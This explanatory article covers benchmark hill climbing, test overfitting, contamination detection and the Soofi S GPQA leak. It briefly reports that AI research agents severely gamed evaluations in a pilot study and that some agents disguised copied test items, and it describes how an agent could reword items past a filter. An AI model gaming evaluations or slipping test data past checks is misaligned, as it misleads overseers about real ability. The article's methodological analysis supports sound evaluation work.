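# Hill climbing and test targeting: how to tell improvement at a task from overfitting to its test

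## Improving at a task and improving on a test

In machine learning, a program acquires an ability from examples instead of from rules written out by a programmer. Developers measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or examples, each with an answer or a grading rule, and a program's score is usually the share it gets right. Developers make a small change, measure the score again and keep the change if the score went up. This procedure is called hill climbing because it resembles a walker in fog reaching high ground by only stepping upward.

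A higher score can mean that the system has become better at the task, such as recognising speech or solving equations. It can also mean that the developers have fitted the system to the particular items in the test, with no matching gain on the task. This is called test targeting, and nobody can tell it from real improvement by the score alone. The difference matters financially. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's rank on public leaderboards correlates with its commercial adoption.

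### The development loop

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early case of hill climbing. In 1986 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a speech-recognition programme whose manager, Charles Wayne, graded the work on shared datasets. The researcher Kenneth Church later recalled that people who had at first objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour.

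The loop has changed little since. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes machine-learning research in general as a repeated cycle of changing the code, running the experiment, reading the result and choosing the next move. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) writes the loop out as an algorithm for an AI agent that works alone. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments, writes down its next change and the reason for it, and submits one training job. When the job ends, it compares the main metric with that of the best version so far. If the new version does better, the agent saves the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and moves on to the next idea.

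Hill climbing keeps or discards each change based only on the test score. A better method can raise that score, but so can luck or a change that suits only the items on this test.

### Three sets of data

The standard protection is to divide the data into three sets. The system learns from the training set. Developers use a validation set, which they keep out of training, to choose between versions. They hold back a test set, also called a holdout, to measure the final system.

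According to Hardt and Recht, the first such division may have been of letters and digits that Bell Labs had collected from 50 writers around 1959. Woody Bledsoe trained his character recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, where it got about 60% of the characters wrong. This error rate measured how well the system read handwriting it had not been trained on. A score on the first 40 writers would not have measured that, because a system can store its training examples and repeat them.

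Choosing between versions of a model by their scores is a kind of fitting, which is why developers use a validation set separate from the test set. A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has picked it partly for quality and partly for luck on those items, so its score is probably too high. A test set avoids this bias only while nobody has used it to choose anything. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a developer who properly tests one model and reports the result, then builds a second model the next day. The developer now knows something about the test set, so it can never again be a test set in the strict sense. The book advises organisers of repeated challenges to keep several test sets and turn the old one into a validation set after each round.

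Few people work this way. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt points out that the rules of statistics call for locking test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet for everyone to use.

### What a score estimates

Behind any test stands a task distribution, the whole population of possible items of which the test is a sample. Write $f$ for the system, $X$ for an item picked at random from that population and $Y$ for its correct answer. Let the loss be 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers rightly. The true risk is then

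$$R[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{loss}(f(X), Y)\right],$$

the system's error rate over every item that could have come up. Nobody can compute this. What developers can compute is the empirical risk, the error rate on the $n$ items of a set $S$ that they actually hold:

$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The generalization gap is the difference between them, $\Delta_{\text{gen}}(f) = R[f] - R_S[f]$. In terms of scores, a system has a gap of six points if it gets 90% on the items used to choose it and would get 84% on new items from the same population.

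Even on a fresh test, a system's score differs by chance from its accuracy on the task as a whole. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger unseen population and gives the standard error of an accuracy $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

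Comparing two systems widens the margin. If a second system scores about the same on a different 1,000 items, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. Testing both on the same items helps, because the same items tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. Many of the changes that a hill climber keeps raise the score by less than that. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

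Which statistics to use depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

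A system that improves on the whole population of similar items may still not have improved at the task as people ordinarily understand it. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, call a dataset with its metric a "learning problem" and keep "task" for the abstract activity, such as classifying images. A benchmark is a learning problem offered as an indicator of progress on a task. How well it indicates progress depends on what it contains. In the best-known ImageNet benchmark, for example, 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

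A system can therefore do well on new items from the same source and still have learned something narrow. In one experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads. They tuned their method against a single benchmark and achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks not used in the tuning, the same method achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

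### Six practices

Suppose a team has a language model that solves 800 of the 1,000 competition mathematics problems in a benchmark. The benchmark also has a public training split of several thousand other problems. The team wants a higher score and could do any of these things:

1. Choose between training recipes by their scores on a validation set, and run the test once at the end.
2. Choose between recipes by the test score itself, hundreds of times.
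3. Train on the public training split, or on other problems of the same format.
4. Read which test items the model failed, and write new training problems on those topics.
5. Train on paraphrases of the test items.
6. Train on the test items.

Few people object to using a validation set to choose between versions of a model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops medical models and is instructed to work this way. The agent uses the validation set to decide whether to keep or discard each change. It uses the test set only after this loop has ended, following a separate file of rules.

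In the most extreme case, a model is trained on the test items themselves, and its score no longer measures its ability at the task. A program that only looked up stored answers would score 100% on the thousand problems and solve no new ones. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* classes training on test items as the most direct form of benchmark gaming, its term for strategic actions that aim to raise a particular model's place on a leaderboard. Few people defend training on paraphrases of the items either, since the wording changes but the problem and its answer stay the same.

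Opinion divides over the practices in between. Textbooks treat choosing by the test score as an error. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook, quoted by Hardt and Recht, called it "training on the testing data". If a hundred versions of the model all had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would score about 83% on the 1,000 problems by luck alone. Real versions of one model share most of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, and there are mathematical bounds on how fast it can grow. Liao and colleagues also report that a decade of reuse led to little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks, including ImageNet. Developers can therefore disagree about whether the same several hundred test runs are a problem, depending on whether they rely on the textbooks or on these benchmark results.

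The public split is meant for training, so training on it seems acceptable under the traditional rule, which Hardt's essay sums up as "Anything goes on the training set." It becomes questionable when the developer then presents the score as evidence of general mathematical ability. Practice on the format is practice at the task if the task is competition problems in that format, but if the task is mathematics, some of the gain may come from familiarity with how the questions look and the answer format the grader requires. People who agree on every fact about the training can still disagree about what the score shows because they have different task distributions in mind.

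Writing new problems on the failed topics is the hardest case to classify, because it usually produces both real improvement and gains limited to the test. Suppose competition mathematics consists of 1,000 equally common topics, and the model has mastered 800 of them and always fails on the other 200. A random test of 1,000 items will contain about 200 failures, but because some topics repeat, these will cover only about 126 of the 200 weak topics. The team writes training problems on those 126 topics, and the model then solves half of the questions in them. Its test score rises from 80% to about 90%, but its accuracy on new problems rises only from 80% to about 86.3%, because the 74 weak topics missing from the test are as weak as before. About 6.3 points of the 10-point gain on the test therefore carry over to new problems.

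*MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated loop that uses one evaluation set to find a model's failures, select the next version and decide when to stop. It warns that the selected model may specialise in that set, and recommends a separate held-out set for the final report. If a team keeps such a set, reading the failures on the first one is ordinary debugging on validation data. The problem arises when the team reports a score on items it has read as though they were new.

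The list is only roughly ordered. A statistician might well swap training on the public split and choosing by the test score, because only the second uses test items.

### Validity, fairness and blame

Arguments about these cases tend to go wrong because the word "cheating" covers three questions that need separate answers: whether the score is a valid estimate of performance on the task distribution, whether the comparison with rival systems is fair, and whether anyone did something wrong.

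A score can be invalid even when the researcher has broken no rule, because the dataset itself can be flawed. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard image benchmark, had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered model performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Since everyone trained on the same images, the ranking of the models may have been distorted less than their scores.

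A comparison can be unfair even when every score in it is valid. This usually happens because researchers tune their own method at length and run older ones with whatever settings are at hand. Liao and colleagues describe studies of metric learning, in which systems learn to judge how similar two things are. When these studies gave old and new methods the same network architecture and the same amount of computation for tuning, most of the apparent progress disappeared. Comparisons of language models can also be unfair, because some models may be better prepared for a test than others, and outsiders seldom know what data they were trained on. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares a weaker student who prepared for an exam with a better one who did not. The weaker student may well get the higher mark. The marks may accurately predict how each would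 do on a similar exam, but they are a poor guide to which student is better. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test, which makes the comparison fair without anyone having to decide whether earlier preparation was improper.

Misconduct does not always make a measurement less accurate. If a contestant breaks the rules by opening a sealed test file but learns nothing useful from it, the score is as accurate as it was before. A gain that fails to carry over does not prove misconduct either. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), which used language models to search for faster code, notes that a real improvement can show no speed-up under new conditions because the hardware is already at its limit.

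### Why research agents sharpen the problem

A research agent is an AI system that designs, runs and evaluates machine-learning experiments by itself, and it can do so faster than any human team. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports on an agent that the researcher Andrej Karpathy set to improve the training of a small language model. In two days it ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. The changes also made a larger model train 11% faster, so they were not merely fitted to one test. But each of the 700 experiments was also a chance to mistake luck for progress, and Karpathy expects the method to spread to any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

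Agents may also know less than people about the purpose of their work. A human researcher generally knows what a score is for and may suspect a bug if it jumps overnight, while an agent may have been told only to raise the number. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a pilot study in which agents received published scientific code and data as released and tried to improve the reported metric. On 5 of 12 tasks they severely gamed the evaluation, which, according to the paper, "need not require malicious intent".

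## Checking training text for overlap with test items

A model that has seen test items during training can answer them from memory. Researchers call the presence of test items, or close derivatives of them, in the training data "contamination". It usually happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmark questions. The most direct way to find it is to search the training text for the items. Developers search for fragments, because a search for whole items would miss any copy that differed by even a comma.

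### How the n-gram check works

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The check begins by normalizing the test item and the training text, usually by putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation. A program then cuts the item into all its runs of $n$ tokens. An item of $L$ tokens has $L - n + 1$ of these, because each run starts one token later than the one before. The program looks up every run in the training text and works out how much of the item $x$ the matching runs cover:

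$$c_n(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens of } x \text{ that lie in a matching run}}{\text{number of tokens of } x}$$

A test item counts as contaminated if the share of its text that also appears in the training data exceeds a threshold. Before training, developers can delete the matching text from the training data. After training, they can instead report the score on the uncontaminated items next to the score on the whole test.

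Suppose a test contains this question of 27 words: "A jar holds 12 red marbles and 18 blue ones. What share of the marbles is red? Give your answer as a fraction in its lowest terms." The training text might contain any of the following:

- an exact copy
- an edited copy, with "bag" for "jar" and "What share of the total is red?" as the second sentence
- a paraphrase: "There are 18 blue marbles and 12 red marbles in a jar. As a simplified fraction, what proportion are red?"
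- a different exercise, about the boys and girls in a class, that ends with the same instruction to give the answer as a fraction in its lowest terms

| Text in the training data | Longest shared run | Share covered at n = 8 | Share covered at n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 27 words | 100% | 100% |
| Edited copy | 12 words | 89% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 3 words | 0% | 0% |
| Different exercise | 10 words | 37% | 0% |

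Searching for shared runs of 13 words catches only the exact copy, because two changed words are enough to hide the edited copy. Runs of 8 words catch both copies, but they also match the exercise that shares only a stock phrase with the test item. A developer who treats any match as contamination will therefore throw out a good test item. A threshold of 50% would flag the edited copy but not the exercise. No threshold would catch the paraphrase, because it shares only "12 red marbles" with the original.

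The result also depends on whether the check counts words or eight-word runs. The edited copy covers 89% of the question's words but contains only 10 of its 20 eight-word runs, because one changed word breaks every run that includes it. A rule that flags an item only if at least 70% of its runs appear in the training text would pass this one as clean.

### The rules that laboratories chose

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that OpenAI used one rule to clean GPT-3's training data and another to report the overlap that remained. The cleaning program searched for runs of 13 words that the training text shared with any benchmark. It deleted each match and a 200-character window around it, and it dropped any document that this cut into more than ten pieces. It ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, because most of those were legal boilerplate or common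 phrases. An earlier version deleted whole documents, so it could remove a book because a Wikipedia article in some test quoted one line of it.

The filter had a bug that let long documents through. OpenAI discovered this only in the later analysis, when retraining would have cost too much, and left out of the paper several benchmarks that overlapped almost completely with the training text. In that analysis, OpenAI set the length of a matching run separately for each benchmark, between 8 and 13 words for most of them, and called an item "dirty" if it had at least one match. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that an 8-gram rule is impractical for benchmarks with items shorter than eight words.

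Other laboratories chose different rules for identifying overlap. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes those for Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the one for Llama 3.

| Model | What the developers searched for | How they judged an item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 8 to 13 words for most benchmarks | Contaminated if one run matched |
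| PaLM | 8-grams | Contaminated if over 70% of its runs matched |
| GPT-4 | Three random strings of 50 characters | Contaminated if a string matched |
| Llama 2 | Runs of 10 or more tokens, with up to four mismatches allowed | Graded by the share of its tokens in matching runs |
| Llama 3 | 8-grams | Contaminated if the share of its tokens in matching runs passed a threshold set for each benchmark |

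The values of $n$ are not strictly comparable, because GPT-3's runs are measured in words and Singh and colleagues count tokens. Thirteen words usually make more than 13 tokens.

Laboratories had not agreed on a rule for detecting overlap by 2025. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks reported in model releases. DeepSeek-R1 used 10-grams, Olmo 3 used 13-grams, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used a mixture of exact matches, substrings and 20-grams. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for similar meaning, and it does not name the method. Outside the laboratories, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches for the 50-character string starting at each word of a test item, then assigns the item one of three grades based on how many strings it finds. This avoids GPT-4's reliance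 on three randomly chosen strings.

### What the flagged items reveal about a score

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), the teams behind GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 all compared scores on clean and flagged items and found that contamination made little difference to their results. Singh and colleagues call one version of this comparison the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole test minus the score on the clean part. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 82.3% overall and 79.3% on the clean items, for an estimated gain of 3 points.

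The estimate depends on flagging the right items. To see how much the settings matter, Singh and colleagues tested four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models, using runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On PIQA, they found some overlap in 33.8% of the items with runs of 10 tokens and in 67.9% with runs of 8. The additional items were also associated with higher scores, so the researchers counted them as contamination that the longer runs had missed. They saw the same pattern on almost every benchmark.

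Matching shorter runs picks up more stock phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in a mathematics problem, and only a threshold on the share of an item's tokens that match can remove these. The best threshold ranged from about 5% on one benchmark to 40% on another. The most reliable method was to score each item by its longest match alone, which avoided adding up scattered phrases from unrelated documents. This method detected a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 37 for the next best method. The estimated gain for the largest Llama 1 model was 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. If these estimates are roughly right, the laboratories found little effect partly because their rules flagged the wrong items.

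This method has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge. It selects whichever rule produces the largest score gap between flagged and clean items, but something other than memorization can cause a gap. On the reading test DROP, for example, the check flagged over 90% of the items, and GPT-3's score fell from 36.5 on the whole test to 29.5 on the clean part, an estimated gain of 7 points from overlap. But every matching document contained only the passage that accompanies the question, which the test supplies anyway, and not the question or the answer. OpenAI's explanation was that the few remaining items were of a somewhat different kind.

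It therefore matters which part of an item matched. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which repeated OpenAI's analysis on a corpus almost five times as large, reports that 93 of PIQA's 1,838 items had overlaps in both the problem and the solution. OpenAI's rule, which counted any single match, had flagged 526. For Llama 3, Meta followed the recommendations of Singh and colleagues and set a threshold for each benchmark. But on SQuAD and MATH, low thresholds flagged many items even though the overlap produced no gain in score. On MMLU-Pro, 8-grams matched so much of the test that Meta could not estimate the gain well.

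### Searching by meaning

Better settings for n-gram matching do not solve the problem of paraphrases. One alternative is an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can compare every test item with every training text, usually by computing the cosine of the angle between their lists. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) notes that this captures more meaning than n-grams do but still requires someone to pick a threshold. Singh and colleagues tried it in a pilot and found that it missed too many matches.

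Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and a language model as judge to search the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates. A training text is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They first computed embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text, which took about two days on eight H100 processors. This covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining text, because they lacked the resources to embed the rest.

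The researchers needed the judge because similarity alone doesn't reliably identify duplicates. Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8 only 60–85% were. For each test item, they took up to 100 of the closest texts from each training dataset and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge each pair. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge recognised at least 96% of the equivalent ones. It missed 30.4% of the pairs from the programming site CodeForces in which one problem was a special case of the other, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. With 100 candidates for one item, a 5.5% error rate would produce five or six false matches, enough to mark nearly every item as contaminated. The researchers therefore had a stronger model check the pairs that the first one had flagged.

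The search found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. The most effective filter, GPT-4's 50-character rule, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The same project found an exact copy of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. An n-gram check would have found that copy easily, so the developers' filtering must have failed somewhere. They have since corrected it.

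How alarming the search results are depends on whether one accepts the definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its supposed duplicate, a standard exercise in programming courses, the task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list. A student who learned the method from one and applied it to the other would get credit for understanding. Singh and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about factual questions, since a model can only learn a fact if it appears in the training data.

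### What training on reworded items does

Researchers have tried to find out whether such overlap matters by deliberately putting reworded test items into the training data. "Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" (2023) did this with models of up to 13 billion parameters and benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores rose on the items whose rewordings the models had been trained on, although the usual filters did not detect the rewordings.

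Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how training on duplicates of some benchmark items affects scores on the rest. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, the model initially scored 66.0%. After training on newly generated mysteries with the same logical structure as those in one half, it scored 87.5% on that half and 87.9% on the other. Training on texts that were only close to the test items in embedding space changed scores little.

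This result shows that the clean-and-dirty comparison can miss the effect of contamination. A developer who flagged exactly the right half of the test would find the same score on both halves and conclude that contamination had no effect, although the total had risen by more than 20 points.

It is harder to tell whether those 20 points were real improvement. The model's score stayed flat on True Detective, another collection of mysteries, which suggests that it had learned something specific to MuSR. But its score there was close to chance before training, so a modest improvement would probably not have shown up. The training examples also included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and the gains were about four points smaller when a weaker model wrote the reasoning. Some of what the model learned may therefore have been how to work through a mystery.

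The results on the Python exercises support the opposite conclusion. Exact copies raised the score on the studied half by 16.6 points and on the other half by 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Reworded copies looked much more like they taught programming, since they raised the score on the studied half by 8.7 points, on the other half by 7.2, and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On the logic puzzles, reworded copies hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the score by more than 8 points.

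In a further experiment with a smaller dose, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR items, four for each item in the studied half. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unstudied half than the same models trained on the ordinary examples alone. The researchers call the dose realistic because it matches the rate of duplicates they had estimated for MBPP. But they found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data, and simple Python exercises like those in MBPP are probably far more common on the web than elaborate murder mysteries like those in MuSR. The experiment shows that a small dose can raise scores, but it is weak evidence about how much contamination has raised existing MuSR scores.

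### The Soofi S disclosure

In 2026, a German consortium discovered how easily reworded test items can get into training data by accident. It had trained Soofi S, an open model for German and English, on about 27 trillion tokens. The data included QA-base, a collection that was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for annealing, a late stage of training in which developers use their best data and lower the learning rate.

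Shortly after the release, members of the public examining QA-base noticed that it also contained paraphrased items from GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions. The items appeared in both English and machine-translated German, and some came from the GPQA-Diamond subset, on which the consortium had reported results. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding and explained the cause in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. GPQA has no training split. All its items were published as a single evaluation set, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it took in the whole test.

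The developers had watched benchmark scores throughout annealing and seen nothing odd. The GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, without a jump when the contaminated data was added. Over the same period HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, so the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond did not stand out. Nobody knows how much of that gain came from the leaked items. Droste and colleagues note that a small number of paraphrases produces a slow rise that looks just like real improvement, and say they had never regarded the curves as a defence against contamination.

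A wider audit found the same error with three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The consortium had not used these for its own results, but it disclosed the error so that other people would not mistake high scores on these benchmarks for ability. It removed GPQA-Diamond and its German version from every table and figure, recalculated all the models' averages without them, and withdrew a group of held-out benchmarks that had included GPQA. It also published a corrected QA-base.

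To prevent another leak, the consortium now checks each dataset against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, and screens the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with all its tests. The list addresses the cause of this leak. The n-gram screen would catch verbatim copies but probably not this leak, because most paraphrases would pass it and an English question shares hardly any runs of words with its German translation.

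Outsiders could find the error only because the consortium had published its data. The same is true of the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against holding such discoveries against open developers. With a closed model, outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as whether it can recite test items. Even a developer may conclude that a public test is no longer worth using, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) does for a widely used coding benchmark.

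### What text overlap cannot show

An overlap check can prove that a test item, or something very like it, was in the training data, but it cannot show that the model learned anything from it. A score can still reflect test targeting if the check finds no overlap.

If the team with the thousand mathematics problems runs the test several hundred times and keeps the recipe with the best score, it has used the test items heavily without adding any of their text to the training data. No n-gram check will find an overlap. Nor will one find an overlap if a team reads the failed items and writes new problems on those topics, because the text is original even though the team chose the topics from the test.

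A judge that looks for shared methods might flag some of those new problems because they resemble the test. But a textbook author who had never seen the test could write problems that resemble it just as much. Shared methods, unlike shared wording, are therefore weak evidence of where a text came from, and someone still has to decide how closely practice problems may resemble the test.

OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It had checked that the GSM8K test set was not in GPT-4's training data, but it had deliberately included part of the benchmark's training set. It advised readers to treat the score as something between true transfer from a few examples and "full benchmark-specific tuning". The check ruled out the simplest explanation for a high score, that GPT-4 had trained on the test items, but it could not show how much of the score came from practice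 on the same kind of problem.

### What it asks of an agent that gathers its own data

A research agent that downloads datasets to improve a model can repeat the Soofi S mistake in minutes, and there may be no public release through which others could notice it. The agent first needs to record where each text came from, including which part of which dataset. It should check in the original publication that a split labeled "train" is really the training split. It also has to screen text it generates, because a language model asked to write practice problems may reproduce benchmark items it has memorized. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, many developers now reword existing data on a large scale.

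A thorough check is practical for the amount of data an agent typically collects. At the speed of the Olmo 3 search, embedding one gigabyte of text takes about an hour and a half on a single processor. The agent can check all the text for short n-grams that also appear in the test items, pass the closest embedding matches to a judge, and log what it removed and why, since a reviewer may disagree with the threshold.

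The check creates a risk because whoever runs it needs the test items. An agent that can read the items can also train on them or write training problems based on them. It is safer for a separate program to hold the items, filter the data and return only what passed. Even then, an agent with unlimited attempts could reword a copied item until the filter accepts it, and some agents have disguised copied items. The program should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep every rejected version for a person to inspect.

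## Testing whether a gain survives on new items

An overlap check shows what was in the training data, but developers usually want to know whether the system has become better at its task. The direct way to find out is to test it on new items, drawn in the same way as the old ones, that nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions. By this criterion, a gain is real to the extent that it appears on the new items too. If $A$ stands for a score, the share of a gain that carries over is

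$$\frac{A_{\text{new}}(\text{after}) - A_{\text{new}}(\text{before})}{A_{\text{old}}(\text{after}) - A_{\text{old}}(\text{before})}.$$

For the team that wrote practice problems on its model's weak topics, this share was about 63%.

The formula needs a score for the version before the change because new items rarely match old ones in difficulty. Suppose a change raises the score from 80% to 86% on the old items and from 74% to 78% on 1,000 new ones, so 4 of the 6 points gained carry over. The improved version scores 8 points lower on the new items than on the old, which could be mistaken for overfitting if the earlier version's 6-point gap weren't known. The 4-point gain is a rough estimate. If the two versions' scores on individual items have a correlation of 0.5, its 95% margin is about 2.6 points, so the true gain could be between 1.4 and 6.6 points.

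Both tests also have to use the same software, prompts and sampling settings, and outsiders often cannot check whether they do. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish scores for coding agents with very little information about any of the three.

### Where new items come from

An evaluator can build a new test by following the original procedure. This comes closest to taking a second sample from the same task distribution, but no written procedure specifies every choice. If the people checking photographs for a new version of an image test are slightly more willing to accept unclear ones, the new test will be harder, and they may never notice.

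Altering the old items takes less work than writing new ones, and it keeps the subject and length of each item nearly the same. However, a change often makes an item harder, because the person making it is usually trying to trip up a system that has memorized the original. An altered item is also only partly new, so a system that has memorized the original may still benefit from whatever stayed the same.

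The evaluator can also use items written after the system's training ended. These cannot have been in the training data if the developer gives the right date and the writers did not reuse older material. Their difficulty is the least controlled, because the writers and often the subject matter are different. Benchmark makers also tend to keep the items that current systems fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks from 87 open-source projects, selected because the leading models of the time found them difficult. Those models will probably score lower on such a test than on an older one, even if they never saw the older one in training.

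### Two rebuilt benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran many published classifiers on both the old and new images. Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, and on ImageNet the drop was as large as the accuracy gained over several years of progress.

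They split such a drop into three parts. Write $\hat{A}$ for a measured score and $A$ for the accuracy over the whole population that a test samples. Then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = (\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{old}}) + (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) + (A_{\text{new}} - \hat{A}_{\text{new}}).$$

The first bracketed term comes from fitting the system to the old items, the middle term from a difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the last term from chance in the new sample. Researchers can separate these by comparing the scores of many classifiers, but not from one classifier's scores alone. If reuse of the old test had caused the drop, recent classifiers should have gained little on the new images, because researchers had developed them after years of comparing methods on the old ones.

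Instead, the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and when the researchers plotted new accuracy against old, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope greater than one. On a line with a slope of 1.2, for example, a classifier that is 5 points better on the old test is 6 points better on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that test reuse was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. When they rebuilt the ImageNet test using only images that nearly all human annotators had matched to their category, the drop disappeared.

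The ImageNet scores were therefore poor predictions of accuracy on new images, but the improvements from one classifier to the next were real. An evaluator who looked only at the drop in accuracy could have mistaken a decade of these improvements for overfitting.

Language models gave a more mixed result. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, to match the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They compared the two sets on measures such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Because the models differed so much, a general difference in difficulty could not explain the result. Models that were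 more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization, though the relationship was loose. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so they had also learned some arithmetic.

### Altered programming tasks

By 2026, developers were competing mostly on tests of coding agents. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) presents one such test, of 113 original programming tasks with no published solutions for an agent to look up. Scores on it differ greatly from those on an older test, SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. That drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because DeepSWE's tasks are long and a small model might fail them anyway.

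Lo and Lo (2026) made a closer comparison with a benchmark called MaxxBench. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), they changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some of the changes were small, such as requiring lowercase filenames, but many agents' scores fell sharply. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

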